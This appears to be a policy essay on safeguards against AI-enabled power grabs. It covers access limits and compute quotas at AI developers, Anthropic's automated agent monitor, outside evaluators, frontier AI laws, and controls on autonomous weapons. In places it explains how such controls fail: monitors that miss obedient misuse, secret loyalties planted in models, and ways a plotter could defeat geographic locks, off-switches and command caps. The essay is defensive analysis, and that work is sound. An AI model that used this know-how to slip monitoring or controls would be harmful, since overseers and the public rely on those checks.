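The amount of AI labour inside a company is growing too. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. Many employees share the job of directing those agents. But a manager needs only permission and computing power to put 300 agents to work, whereas he would have to recruit 300 people. Three hundred agents would be 1% of those on the platform and, running day and night, would work as many hours a week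 as 1,260 full-time employees. Somebody would still have to supervise them, because Claude was not yet working fully autonomously in any area of research that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic uses an automated monitor to check every action these agents take before it happens. In August, it blocked about one decision in 47,000. The system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50. This is a sensible way to find agents that break the rules, but it may not catch an agent that faithfully does what an executive asked, unless the monitor also checks whether the executive should be asking.

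### What one person may direct

Developers already limit access by role, giving each employee only the models and tools the job requires. Stix and colleagues propose a stricter version with several levels of access, possibly security clearances, a team to supervise internal use and a separate oversight board. The US government similarly has to clear each person who handles the most dangerous germs and toxins in American laboratories.

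Role-based access keeps most employees away from the strongest models, but a chief executive's role can justify nearly any use of them. A short list of authorised people may even help a chief executive seize power, because fewer colleagues will know what the models can do.

Another safeguard would cap the computing power or number of AI agents each person can use. The software that assigns jobs to machines would block any job that exceeded a person's quota unless other people approved it. Companies already divide scarce chips among teams, so much of the necessary system exists, but caps meant to restrain a senior executive are still only a proposal.

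The quota would have to include agents that other agents start. If one agent can launch ten helpers, and each helper can launch ten more, a single request can produce 111 agents. Computing power is a better unit than the number of agents, since one large model running fast can do more than dozens of small ones. The quota should apply to each project as well as each account, or an executive could spread his work across ten subordinates who each stay under the limit. It should also cover total use over time, as with the computing power in small fine-tuning runs, because someone who uses 5% of a company's machines for 20 weeks has had the equivalent of all of them for a week.

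Ordinary training runs need a large share of a company's chips, so a low ceiling can't apply to every project. A project could exceed the ceiling only if it had a written description and several people approved it. Like the limit on unreviewed models, the ceiling would stop only a plotter who needs many copies of a model, for instance to search a country's military networks for weaknesses.

Purpose limits would allow a request only if it fits the person's official duties. A security engineer has good reason to search the company's software for flaws, but the head of marketing doesn't, and neither has good reason to search the defence ministry's. A developer could enforce this through permissions, for example by letting a hacking agent connect only to machines that the company owns or that a client has asked it to test.

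Requests for advice are harder to police because a lobbyist, a worried director or a plotter might all ask for the same memo on emergency powers, and only another model could read enough such requests to judge them. Anthropic already asks employees to justify access to model weights, but checking every use of a model against the user's duties is a separate proposal. It would also require someone other than the executive using the model to define his duties.

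Under an equal-access rule, a developer that gave an executive a model would have to give it to the board, a broad group of staff and the auditors on the same day, with the same filters. This would reduce the executive's advantage over them without limiting what he can do. If he used the model to find ways around the board, the directors could use it to work out how to stop him, and auditors could use it to search his logs. A partial version exists at Anthropic, where researchers use the company's unreleased models and its main outside evaluator gets much the same internal tools as its own risk teams. A rule that binds the chief executive is still only an idea, and it would give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

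### Keeping a capability or sharing it

If one company or ministry keeps a powerful capability to itself, nobody else can use it in defence, but releasing it to everybody also gives it to criminals and terrorists. Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with several independent parties. Whether that reduces the danger depends on the capability, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates.

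Suppose each trusted party has a 2% chance of trying to abuse a capability, and an attempt that nobody can counter succeeds half the time. If one party has the capability, the risk of a successful abuse is 1%. If five parties have it, the chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If the capability is hacking, the other four can use it to find and repair the same weaknesses. Perhaps only 5% of attempts then succeed, and the overall risk falls to about 0.5%. If the capability is designing biological weapons, the other four can do much less to counter an attempt. If half of attempts still succeed, the risk rises to about 4.8%.

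A developer should therefore decide separately who gets access to each capability. It could give a model that finds software flaws first to the people who maintain the software, then release it more widely once they have fixed the flaws. Strategic and legal advice could go to almost everyone early, since a would-be dictator gains most from it when courts, journalists and opposition parties have nothing comparable. Detailed help with pathogens should stay with a few vetted laboratories, because it could lead to a great many deaths and adds comparatively little to most plans for a coup.

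Having five holders of a model is not much better than having one if the same person can command them all. A president who gives orders to the army, the intelligence service and a national laboratory would control all three copies. It would be better to include rival developers, an outside auditor, technical staff who work for the legislature and perhaps an allied government. They also need enough computing power to use their copies, because an auditor with a login and a small budget can't keep up with a company running thousands of them.

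Sharing access to a model reduces the developer's commercial lead. It also creates more accounts for thieves to steal, although the developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let the other parties use the model through a logged interface.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. The developer's quotas and logs do not cover downloaded copies, and whoever holds a copy can remove its refusals. A plotter who can't get access to his company's best model can use one of these *open-weight* models instead.

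Someone planning a coup can download an open-weight model, but so can his opponents, which makes exclusive access harder to achieve. Independent researchers can also examine the weights for hidden loyalties, though they may well miss them. The overall effect on the risk of a coup depends largely on how far open models trail the best closed ones. If they trail by several months, whoever controls the best closed model has an advantage for that long, and then everyone gets the capabilities that the developer was trying to restrict. Access limits can give defenders time to repair software or prepare other defences, but they can't keep a capability scarce for ever.

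Limits on computing power might still partly work. Running thousands of copies of a model takes a great many chips, whoever trained it, so a cloud company could ask an unusually large customer what the chips are for. As with metering, small-scale use and private data centres would escape notice. A government could also forbid developers to publish the most dangerous models, but it couldn't recall the copies people already had, and fewer people would have access to the newest capabilities.

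### What the law requires

If an executive can exempt himself from an access rule, he can also report that nobody has broken it, so outsiders need information he does not control. Some laws now give them a little of that information.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. US states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53 is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has a frontier safety law, SB 315. The main terms of the European, Californian and New York rules differ considerably.

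| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | AI Act duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Internal use | Risks over the model's whole life, mainly for models that reach the market | Published safety plan must cover it, and the state receives regular risk summaries | Published safety plan must cover it |
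| Outside audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Not required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law, plus a ban on retaliation in the Code | Protection for safety staff, plus an anonymous channel at large developers | No special section |
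| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Lawmakers often wrote these rules with released products in mind, but the wording may also cover models used only inside a company. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use.

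A law can cover a company's internal use of its models without covering misuse by the company's leaders. California's definition of a catastrophic risk, for example, requires that the model contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

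An executive who directs an obedient model to hack into the army's systems is overseeing the model, and the model is not evading anyone's control. If he took power without bloodshed, he might not reach the harm threshold in California's law either. The law also forbids a developer to mislead the public about whether it follows its own safety plan. That could cover an executive who secretly exempts himself from an access rule, if the company has published the rule. New York's final text follows California's closely and has much the same gap.

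The European Code comes closer. Signatories must analyse the risks of dangerous weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the Code lists concentration of power among the other risks for them to consider. Their security measures must address threats from insiders. But the developer is the first to judge whether its own leaders are a danger, and it will probably be slow to conclude that they are.

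For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, and the $1 million that California can charge for a violation would equal about ten minutes of revenue. Neither fine would deter someone who expected to control the country before it was due. Penalties are more useful for making an ordinary company build controls and keep records before anyone is planning a power grab.

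The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a longer draft from June. According to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), that draft set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue. The draft also included whistleblower protections and would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies develop models.

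That override has caused the most opposition. Representative Lori Trahan's office said that the federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These requirements could help against secret loyalties. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and the bill was still not law.

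The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say it is aimed at catastrophic risk and serious safety incidents. Congress could remove any doubt about whether this covers a developer's own leadership by listing their unauthorised use of its models as an incident the company must report.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor and committee are well placed to check an executive, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, but while a presidential appointee might restrain a company executive, they are unlikely to restrain a president who is working with one.

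Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute these redactions as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

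These are much better terms than METR had before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication and redact anything, although Anthropic made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was also separate from the new arrangement. Anthropic could redact any information that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which of them depended on missing evidence.

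Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and would have helped rivals speed up too. His reason is plausible, but a company hiding misconduct could give the same one. A second evaluator with full access could judge whether the redactions were fair without making the redacted details public.

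METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is encouraging evidence of independence on a technical question, though accusing the chief executive of plotting a power grab would be a harder test.

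Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them, which experts call a weakness in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The same article reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it takes no money. After the Enron scandal, American law put independent directors, instead of managers, in charge of hiring a listed company's auditor. AI companies could have independent directors choose their evaluators too, or let a regulator assign them.

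A public evaluator would not need an invitation to test models. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI systems, a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That could pay for a lot of expertise. But the center is part of the Commerce Department and so answers to the president, which is a reason to keep private evaluators too.

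The remaining limits on METR's access matter more for power grabs than for most other dangers. It can't see customer data, so it might miss a secret arrangement with a ministry. It can't see legally privileged documents either, and an executive could route sensitive plans through the company's lawyers. American courts don't protect communications meant to further a crime, but an evaluator can't ask a court for a document it doesn't know exists.

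Six people are also very few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that they cannot audit a frontier lab, and that the largest banks, with which Anthropic compares itself, have teams of resident examiners. Even if the six spent their entire working week on the 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's system flags, they would have less than nine seconds for each. They would do better to investigate a few questions thoroughly, such as whether any senior person has used a model outside the logged system.

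Desks and computers for evaluators cost a developer next to nothing. Staff time, leaks and delay are bigger burdens. If an evaluator took two weeks to examine each new model before employees could use it, the three models that Anthropic finished between July and October would have waited six weeks in total. A rival without such a rule could use that time to catch up, which is a good reason to apply the same rule to every leading developer.

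### Employees who report misuse

Employees may notice things that an evaluator would never think to ask about. A data-centre engineer might see a large computing job with no listed owner, or an executive assistant might find out that the chief executive has his own copy of a model.

California's new protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe the company poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law. The engineer and the assistant may fall outside that group and have to rely on general whistleblower law. Because the statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, an employee who suspects a bloodless coup also can't be sure it protects her.

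Large developers in California must also run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and regularly update their officers and directors on the complaints it receives. If a complaint accuses an officer or director, the company need not send it to that person. This exception is sensible, but anonymity still offers little protection to someone who reports something only a few people knew about.

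Companies can also use exit agreements to discourage employees from speaking. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Some employees speak publicly anyway. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" when he left Anthropic in September 2026. A public resignation draws attention, but the person who resigns can no longer observe what happens inside the company.

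Automation weakens whistleblowing in the same way it weakens refusal. Forethought describes a developer whose AI systems design weapons without any human workers who might report it. To keep reporting possible, a company could require at least a few people from different teams to understand each major project its agents carry out.

### The board and the chief executive

A board can dismiss the chief executive, which evaluators and whistleblowers cannot do. To use that power in time, the directors need their own information. The head of security and the outside evaluators should be able to report to them without going through the chief executive, and the directors should have lawyers and technical advisers whom the executive did not choose. The European Code similarly calls for signatories to make a board committee or another independent body responsible for overseeing risk.

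Even a well-informed board may not be able to make a dismissal last. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. That outcome depended on the staff because the company could not operate without them. If AI did most of the work, employees' support would be less useful to an executive facing dismissal, but employees would also have less power to stop him.

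Some boards are weak by design. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace directors who oppose him. Anthropic instead created a trust that can choose a majority of its board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. But a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Dismissing a chief executive also has to end his access to the company's computers. While his credentials still work, he could copy weights or tell agents to lock other people out. The board should therefore be able to have his access revoked within minutes by staff who do not need his approval, and it should rehearse this before the need arises.

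Directors may also face pressure from outside the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board was reportedly preparing to remove him, and on 17 November it said it did not intend to bring him back. According to Lau and colleagues, Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors, who reinstated him by 23 November. Nobody had accused Huang of using AI to seize power. But if a president can get a chief executive reinstated in 11 days, a board is a poor defence against a plot that the two of them share.

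## Limits on military AI and on who commands it

Soldiers may obstruct a plot that begins in a company or a president's office by refusing orders or stalling, as some did in Seoul. *Autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, could replace those soldiers. One official commanding a thousand such weapons could surround the parliament without needing any subordinate to obey.

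The United States does not have such a force yet. A Pentagon official, responding to the findings in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. But the Pentagon quietly revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and the new version states that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The administration also requested $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative for fiscal 2027, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

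### Catching mistakes and preventing coups

Many proposals for military AI would keep a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person has to approve each attack. This person can catch the machine's mistakes. If the software marks a school bus as a missile launcher, they can look at the picture and refuse. The requirement is a much weaker safeguard against a coup, because the plotter may have chosen the person who gives approval, or may be that person. For example, a general attacking the parliament could meet the requirement by personally approving every strike.

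*Dispersed command* means dividing control of weapons so that no one person can direct enough of them to seize power. It protects against a general plotting a coup but does little to prevent mistakes. If a hundred officers each command ten drones and all the drones run the same faulty software, any of the drones may attack a school bus.

Human approval gives some protection against a coup as long as it requires many people. If one operator can handle ten drones, 1,000 drones need 100 operators, and a plotter has to win over many of them. If better software lets one operator handle 500, the plotter needs only two. A human would still have to approve each attack, but that rule would lose most of its value against a coup. The Pentagon's revised doctrine describes a further step, in which AI starts actions and people only monitor them.

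### A thousand drones under two designs

Forethought describes two ways to disperse command. An army could keep its existing hierarchy and put each junior officer in charge of a small group of weapons, so that a general can command a large force only through human subordinates. Or it could let a large group of weapons act together but require several people to approve the group's orders.

Suppose an army has 1,000 armed drones, and a general wants 300 of them to seize the capital. Under the first design, each lieutenant commands ten drones and each major commands ten lieutenants, so the general needs at least three majors and 30 lieutenants to obey him. An order reaches the drones only if both the major and the lieutenant obey. If each officer independently had a one-half chance of obeying, the general could expect to get about 250 drones. Some of the officers commanding the other 750 might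 defend the parliament.

Under the second design, the drones accept an order only when four of six named officials have signed it. If the general is one of the six, he still needs three of the others to sign.

| | Spread among officers | Signed by four of six officials |
|---|---|---|
| People the general needs, to misuse 300 drones | 33 | 3 |
| People the general needs, to misuse all 1,000 | 110 | 3 |
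| What each person sees | An order for 10 or 100 drones | The whole order |
| Delay in war | Six minutes for the whole force, none for local defence | Five minutes for every new order |
| Effect if an enemy kills one person | A lieutenant's ten drones lose their commander | Four of the remaining five must sign |
| Effect if an enemy kills three people | 30 drones lose their commanders, if all three are lieutenants | All 1,000 drones stop receiving new orders |

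The delays are guesses, three minutes for each level of the hierarchy and five for collecting the signatures.

The 33 people in the first design are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because the general has 110 officers to choose from and may have spent years promoting the ones he trusts. Each lieutenant sees only an order to send ten drones to a street corner, and a good story, perhaps about terrorists, could persuade all of them at once. The six officials, by contrast, see the whole plan, and some of them can come from outside the army. Forethought suggests requiring more signatures for larger changes in objectives, and possibly letting a court veto unlawful orders.

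The second design is more dangerous in war. Enemy drones flying at 180 kilometres an hour cover 15 kilometres in five minutes, so they could arrive just as the fourth official signs. The officials can reduce this danger by approving some orders in advance, such as shooting down anything that flies at a base. They would then need to sign only when the general wanted to attack a new kind of target or move to a new area. They should also work in different places and have deputies, since an enemy would otherwise know which three people to kill.

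An army could combine the designs by using the ordinary hierarchy for war abroad and adding joint approval for any armed use at home. The general would then need both the 33 officers and the three officials to use force at home, while forces fighting abroad would not have to wait for joint approval.

The Pentagon is moving towards a single headquarters for autonomous weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, with "service-like authorities" for spreading autonomous and robotic systems across the forces. In the American system, services such as the Army train and equip forces, and separate combatant commanders direct them in war. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker,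 2026) reports that Hegseth also spoke of moving decisions and money closer to frontline units, and that each service will set up its own component of the command. These plans do not require one general to direct every drone in battle, but a single headquarters could make it much easier to give one person that power later.

The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start work by 1 October 2027. A cap on how many weapons any one officer may direct would be easier to introduce before then than afterwards, but Congress may not get the chance to require such a cap. Creating a new combatant command requires a law, yet the two officials planning this one wrote in a memo of 30 November that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent (2026) obtained the memo and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm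 up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Geographic locks, off-switches and caps

A rule about who may command a weapon can stop a determined general only if something enforces it. Engineers could build limits into each weapon using simple parts that the AI model cannot alter, but someone would still have to control access to those parts.

A *geographic lock* stops a weapon from firing outside permitted areas. A small controller, separate from the model, compares the weapon's position with a stored map and disconnects the trigger wherever the map forbids firing. Any command to fire that the model sends there has no effect.

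Whoever can change the map in a geographic lock controls where the military system can operate, so if the commander can change it, the lock prevents only accidents. The Chinese manufacturer DJI used to block its drones from flying near many American airports, but in 2025 it replaced the blocks with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. A military lock should accept a new map only if several people have signed it, including some outside the chain of command, such as a judge or the leaders of the legislature.

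An enemy would probably attack the position signal instead. Satellite navigation signals are weak, and a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. Designers have to decide what a weapon does when it cannot determine its position. An enemy with a jammer can disarm a weapon that won't fire without a known position, but if the weapon fires anyway, the commander can jam his own drones over the capital and use them there. He could also broadcast false signals that make the drones appear to be in another country. Sensors that track the weapon's own movements make jamming and false signals less effective, but their errors grow during a long flight.

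Forethought tentatively suggests a firm rule against fully autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. The weapons could fight abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but human soldiers would deal with any domestic uprising. This is a good principle, but a controller that has only a position and a map cannot distinguish an invader from a protester, so the exception for invaders would still depend on the judgement of the model or the commander.

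Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch that does not depend on the model. For example, a separate receiver could cut the power to a weapon's motors when it gets a valid code. This would work even on a weapon with a secret loyalty. People the commander does not control should hold the codes, because otherwise he could use them to shut down just the drones of officers who opposed him.

A mistaken shutdown in battle, unlike a mistaken pause inside a company, could kill the soldiers the drones were protecting, so it would be reasonable to require two people to authorize any shutdown. An enemy could also steal a shutdown code and use it, which is a reason to give each group of ten drones its own code, so that one stolen code would stop 1% of the force instead of all of it.

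A plotter can defeat a remote off switch by jamming the signal or removing the receiver. The alternative is to have each weapon disarm itself unless it receives fresh permission at regular intervals. Blocking the signal then no longer keeps the weapon armed, but an enemy can disarm it by jamming the permission. A longer interval means the enemy has to jam for longer, but it also gives the plotter more time before the weapon disarms. With a 24-hour interval, this safeguard might have been useless against Yoon, whose martial law lasted about six hours.

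Soldiers may also dislike any lock that could fail in a war. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for America's Minuteman missiles, said commanders had set the missiles' unlocking codes to eight zeros to avoid losing time. The Air Force has denied this.

*Caps on force per commander* would enforce the first of the two designs. Each drone would obey only the officers on its stored list, and the system that manages the lists would refuse to give any officer more than ten drones. Whoever runs that system holds the key to it, so a general who controlled it could raise the cap. A general who didn't could still collect 30 lieutenants' passwords and command 300 drones himself. Physical security keys would prevent this, unless he collected those too. If an officer were killed, ten drones would be left without orders, so each officer needs a deputy whom the drones already recognise. The cap also has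 to reflect what each weapon can do, because a single large armed drone may be as powerful as dozens of small ones.

A commander who controls the workshop can get around all of these limits, since a mechanic can replace a weapon's controller in a few hours. Inspectors from outside the command should therefore check the weapons and seal the critical parts. They should also check robots that were not built as weapons but could quickly be armed. Forethought makes the same point about factories that could switch from making ordinary drones to making military ones.

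Buying from several suppliers protects against a different danger, a secret loyalty already in the weapons when they are bought. If four companies each made 250 of the 1,000 drones, a loyalty planted by one of them would affect only its 250. But if all four used the same developer's model, a loyalty in that model could affect every drone. Forethought therefore wants the models to come from different developers too.

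### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

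The directive also calls for realistic testing. Weapons must stay within the time and area the commander intended, or else end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

This is a sensible procedure for keeping unreliable weapons out of the field, but it offers little protection against a president, because everyone who carries it out works for him. The directive is also only an internal order, and Forethought notes that the Pentagon's leaders could replace or cancel it at any point. They would not need majorities in both chambers of Congress, as a president does to repeal a law. The directive has lasted since 2012 under presidents of both parties, so it is more durable than its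 legal status suggests, but it has lasted because each administration found it acceptable.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon in a memorandum to update the policy within 90 days (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The deadline fell around September, but public reporting up to early December does not make clear whether the Pentagon met it or what a new version would change.

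### Using the armed forces at home

Two older laws govern the use of American forces inside the country, and neither mentions AI. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use "any part of" the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

The Act applies to the person who uses the forces, so it does not matter that a drone cannot be imprisoned. A general who sent armed drones to arrest the opposition would very probably be using part of the Army, just as if he had sent infantry.

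The legal limits on lending autonomous drones to the police are less certain. Congress lets the military lend equipment to the police, and some courts have held that the 1878 Act restricts the use of troops but not of equipment. A related law requires the defense secretary to prevent direct participation in searches and arrests "by a member" of the forces, and a drone is not a member. The distinction between troops and equipment made sense when equipment needed a person to operate it, but a government lawyer could now argue that an autonomous drone on loan to the police is only equipment.

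The Act also leaves out National Guard troops under a governor's command, and federal police agencies. A president could avoid it altogether by having the Department of Homeland Security buy its own drones.

Enforcement is also slow. President Trump sent National Guard soldiers and Marines to Los Angeles in June 2025, and a federal judge ruled nearly three months later that the government had broken the Act there. The government appealed. Prosecutors have almost never brought criminal charges under the Act, and federal prosecutors answer to the president.

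The Insurrection Act is the main exception. It lets the president use the armed forces when a state asks for help against an insurrection, or without a request if he considers that unlawful resistance has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. One section allows him to act through the militia, the armed forces "or by any other means", which seems broad enough to cover any AI system. He has to order the insurgents to disperse, but he needs nobody's approval. In 1827 the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia, and later courts have been reluctant to second-guess such decisions.

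The Insurrection Act does not allow a president to close Congress or cancel an election. With human troops, that limit has some force even before a judge rules, because officers can see that an order exceeds it and refuse. A president with autonomous weapons could use the Act to bring them lawfully into the capital, and nobody would then be in a position to refuse an unlawful order. Congress could state that the Act does not cover fully autonomous weapons, or require joint approval before anyone uses them within the United States.

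### Three Senate bills

Three Democratic senators introduced bills on military AI in 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons drew attention to the subject. MeriTalk compares Adam Schiff's HALO Act, Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, and Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* covers Slotkin's bill in more detail.

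| | HALO Act | Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | AI Guardrails Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 8 June | 2 June | March |
| Human authority | A designated commander keeps ultimate authority over any use of force involving AI weapons | Restricts fully autonomous weapons | No lethal strike without human authorisation |
| Records | How people made decisions and selected targets | None reported | None reported |
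| Senior approval | Formal review before development or fielding, and after major changes | Senior officials approve certain "high-consequence actions" | None reported |
| Domestic use | No profiling based only on constitutionally protected activity, and no illegal collection of personal data | Restricts AI in domestic surveillance | Bans AI-aided mass surveillance of Americans |

The HALO Act would do the most to help investigators after the fact, because it requires records and gives military whistleblowers confidential and anonymous channels. Its limits on profiling and data would also apply when the Pentagon supports other federal agencies, which would narrow the gap that lending surveillance capabilities creates. Its rule on human authority offers less protection against a coup than it appears to, because the designated commander with ultimate authority over the drones could be the one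 plotting it.

Gillibrand's bill comes closest to joint approval, since a senior official could stop a commander from taking a dangerous step. This would obstruct a rogue colonel, but a president or defense secretary could probably find an official willing to approve.

As reported, all three bills treat domestic use mainly as a surveillance issue. None of their reported terms would limit how many weapons one person may command or bar armed autonomous weapons from American cities.

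### The defence act for fiscal 2027

Any of this would most likely become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft in June by 18 votes to 9, as MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports. According to the Arms Control Association, the text on autonomous weapons largely follows a bill by senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it.

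The draft would write the directive's standard of human judgment and its review process into law. Autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or shut them down, and have a fail-safe that gives people manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it could help choose nuclear targets, which Gillibrand's bill would forbid. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. Its independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two-thirds, would check that the weapons work in realistic conditions.

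Putting the standard into law would be a clear improvement, because a defense secretary could no longer cancel it alone. But most of these provisions give commanders better control of their weapons, which would also help a commander planning a coup. The shutdown requirement would help far more if someone outside the chain of command controlled one of the switches. The records could help convict a plotter whose coup failed. The draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic bills, and it would create a separate command for autonomous systems.

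The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. It includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier because Democrats objected to military action against Iran and to the size of the budget.

The act was still unfinished at the beginning of December 2026, so none of these provisions was law. By then, support for the new command looked tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Senate committee in January. Reed helped write the AI provisions and will be well placed to try again if they drop out of this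 year's act, though President Trump could still veto the result.

### The military case against limits

Military leaders have serious reasons to resist many of these limits. An autonomous defence can respond to incoming missiles in seconds, while an army that has to wait for signatures may be defeated before it can respond. When Hegseth announced the new command, he argued that war was changing faster than the Pentagon's procedures. The limits could also weaken deterrence. A rival that knows it could disable 1,000 drones by killing three people has a reason to strike first, and its hackers could target every off-switch. Rivals may also build autonomous forces with no such limits. Forethought concedes that some rules would slow adoption, and that protecting democracy is of little use if the democracy then loses to a foreign power.

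The need for speed is a strong reason to let military AI act without waiting for approval in individual engagements, but a weak one for the decisions that matter most in a coup. A drone may have only two seconds to hit a missile, but a government can take five minutes to decide whether to send armed drones into its own capital. Requiring joint approval for domestic use would not hinder a force fighting overseas.

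Dispersed command can also make an army harder to defeat. If 100 officers can each fight on with ten drones, an enemy gains little by bombing headquarters. If a single commander controls the whole force, a spy who steals one set of credentials may gain control of all of it. Deterrence is therefore a reason to spread command through the hierarchy rather than rely on a small group of approvers in one building.

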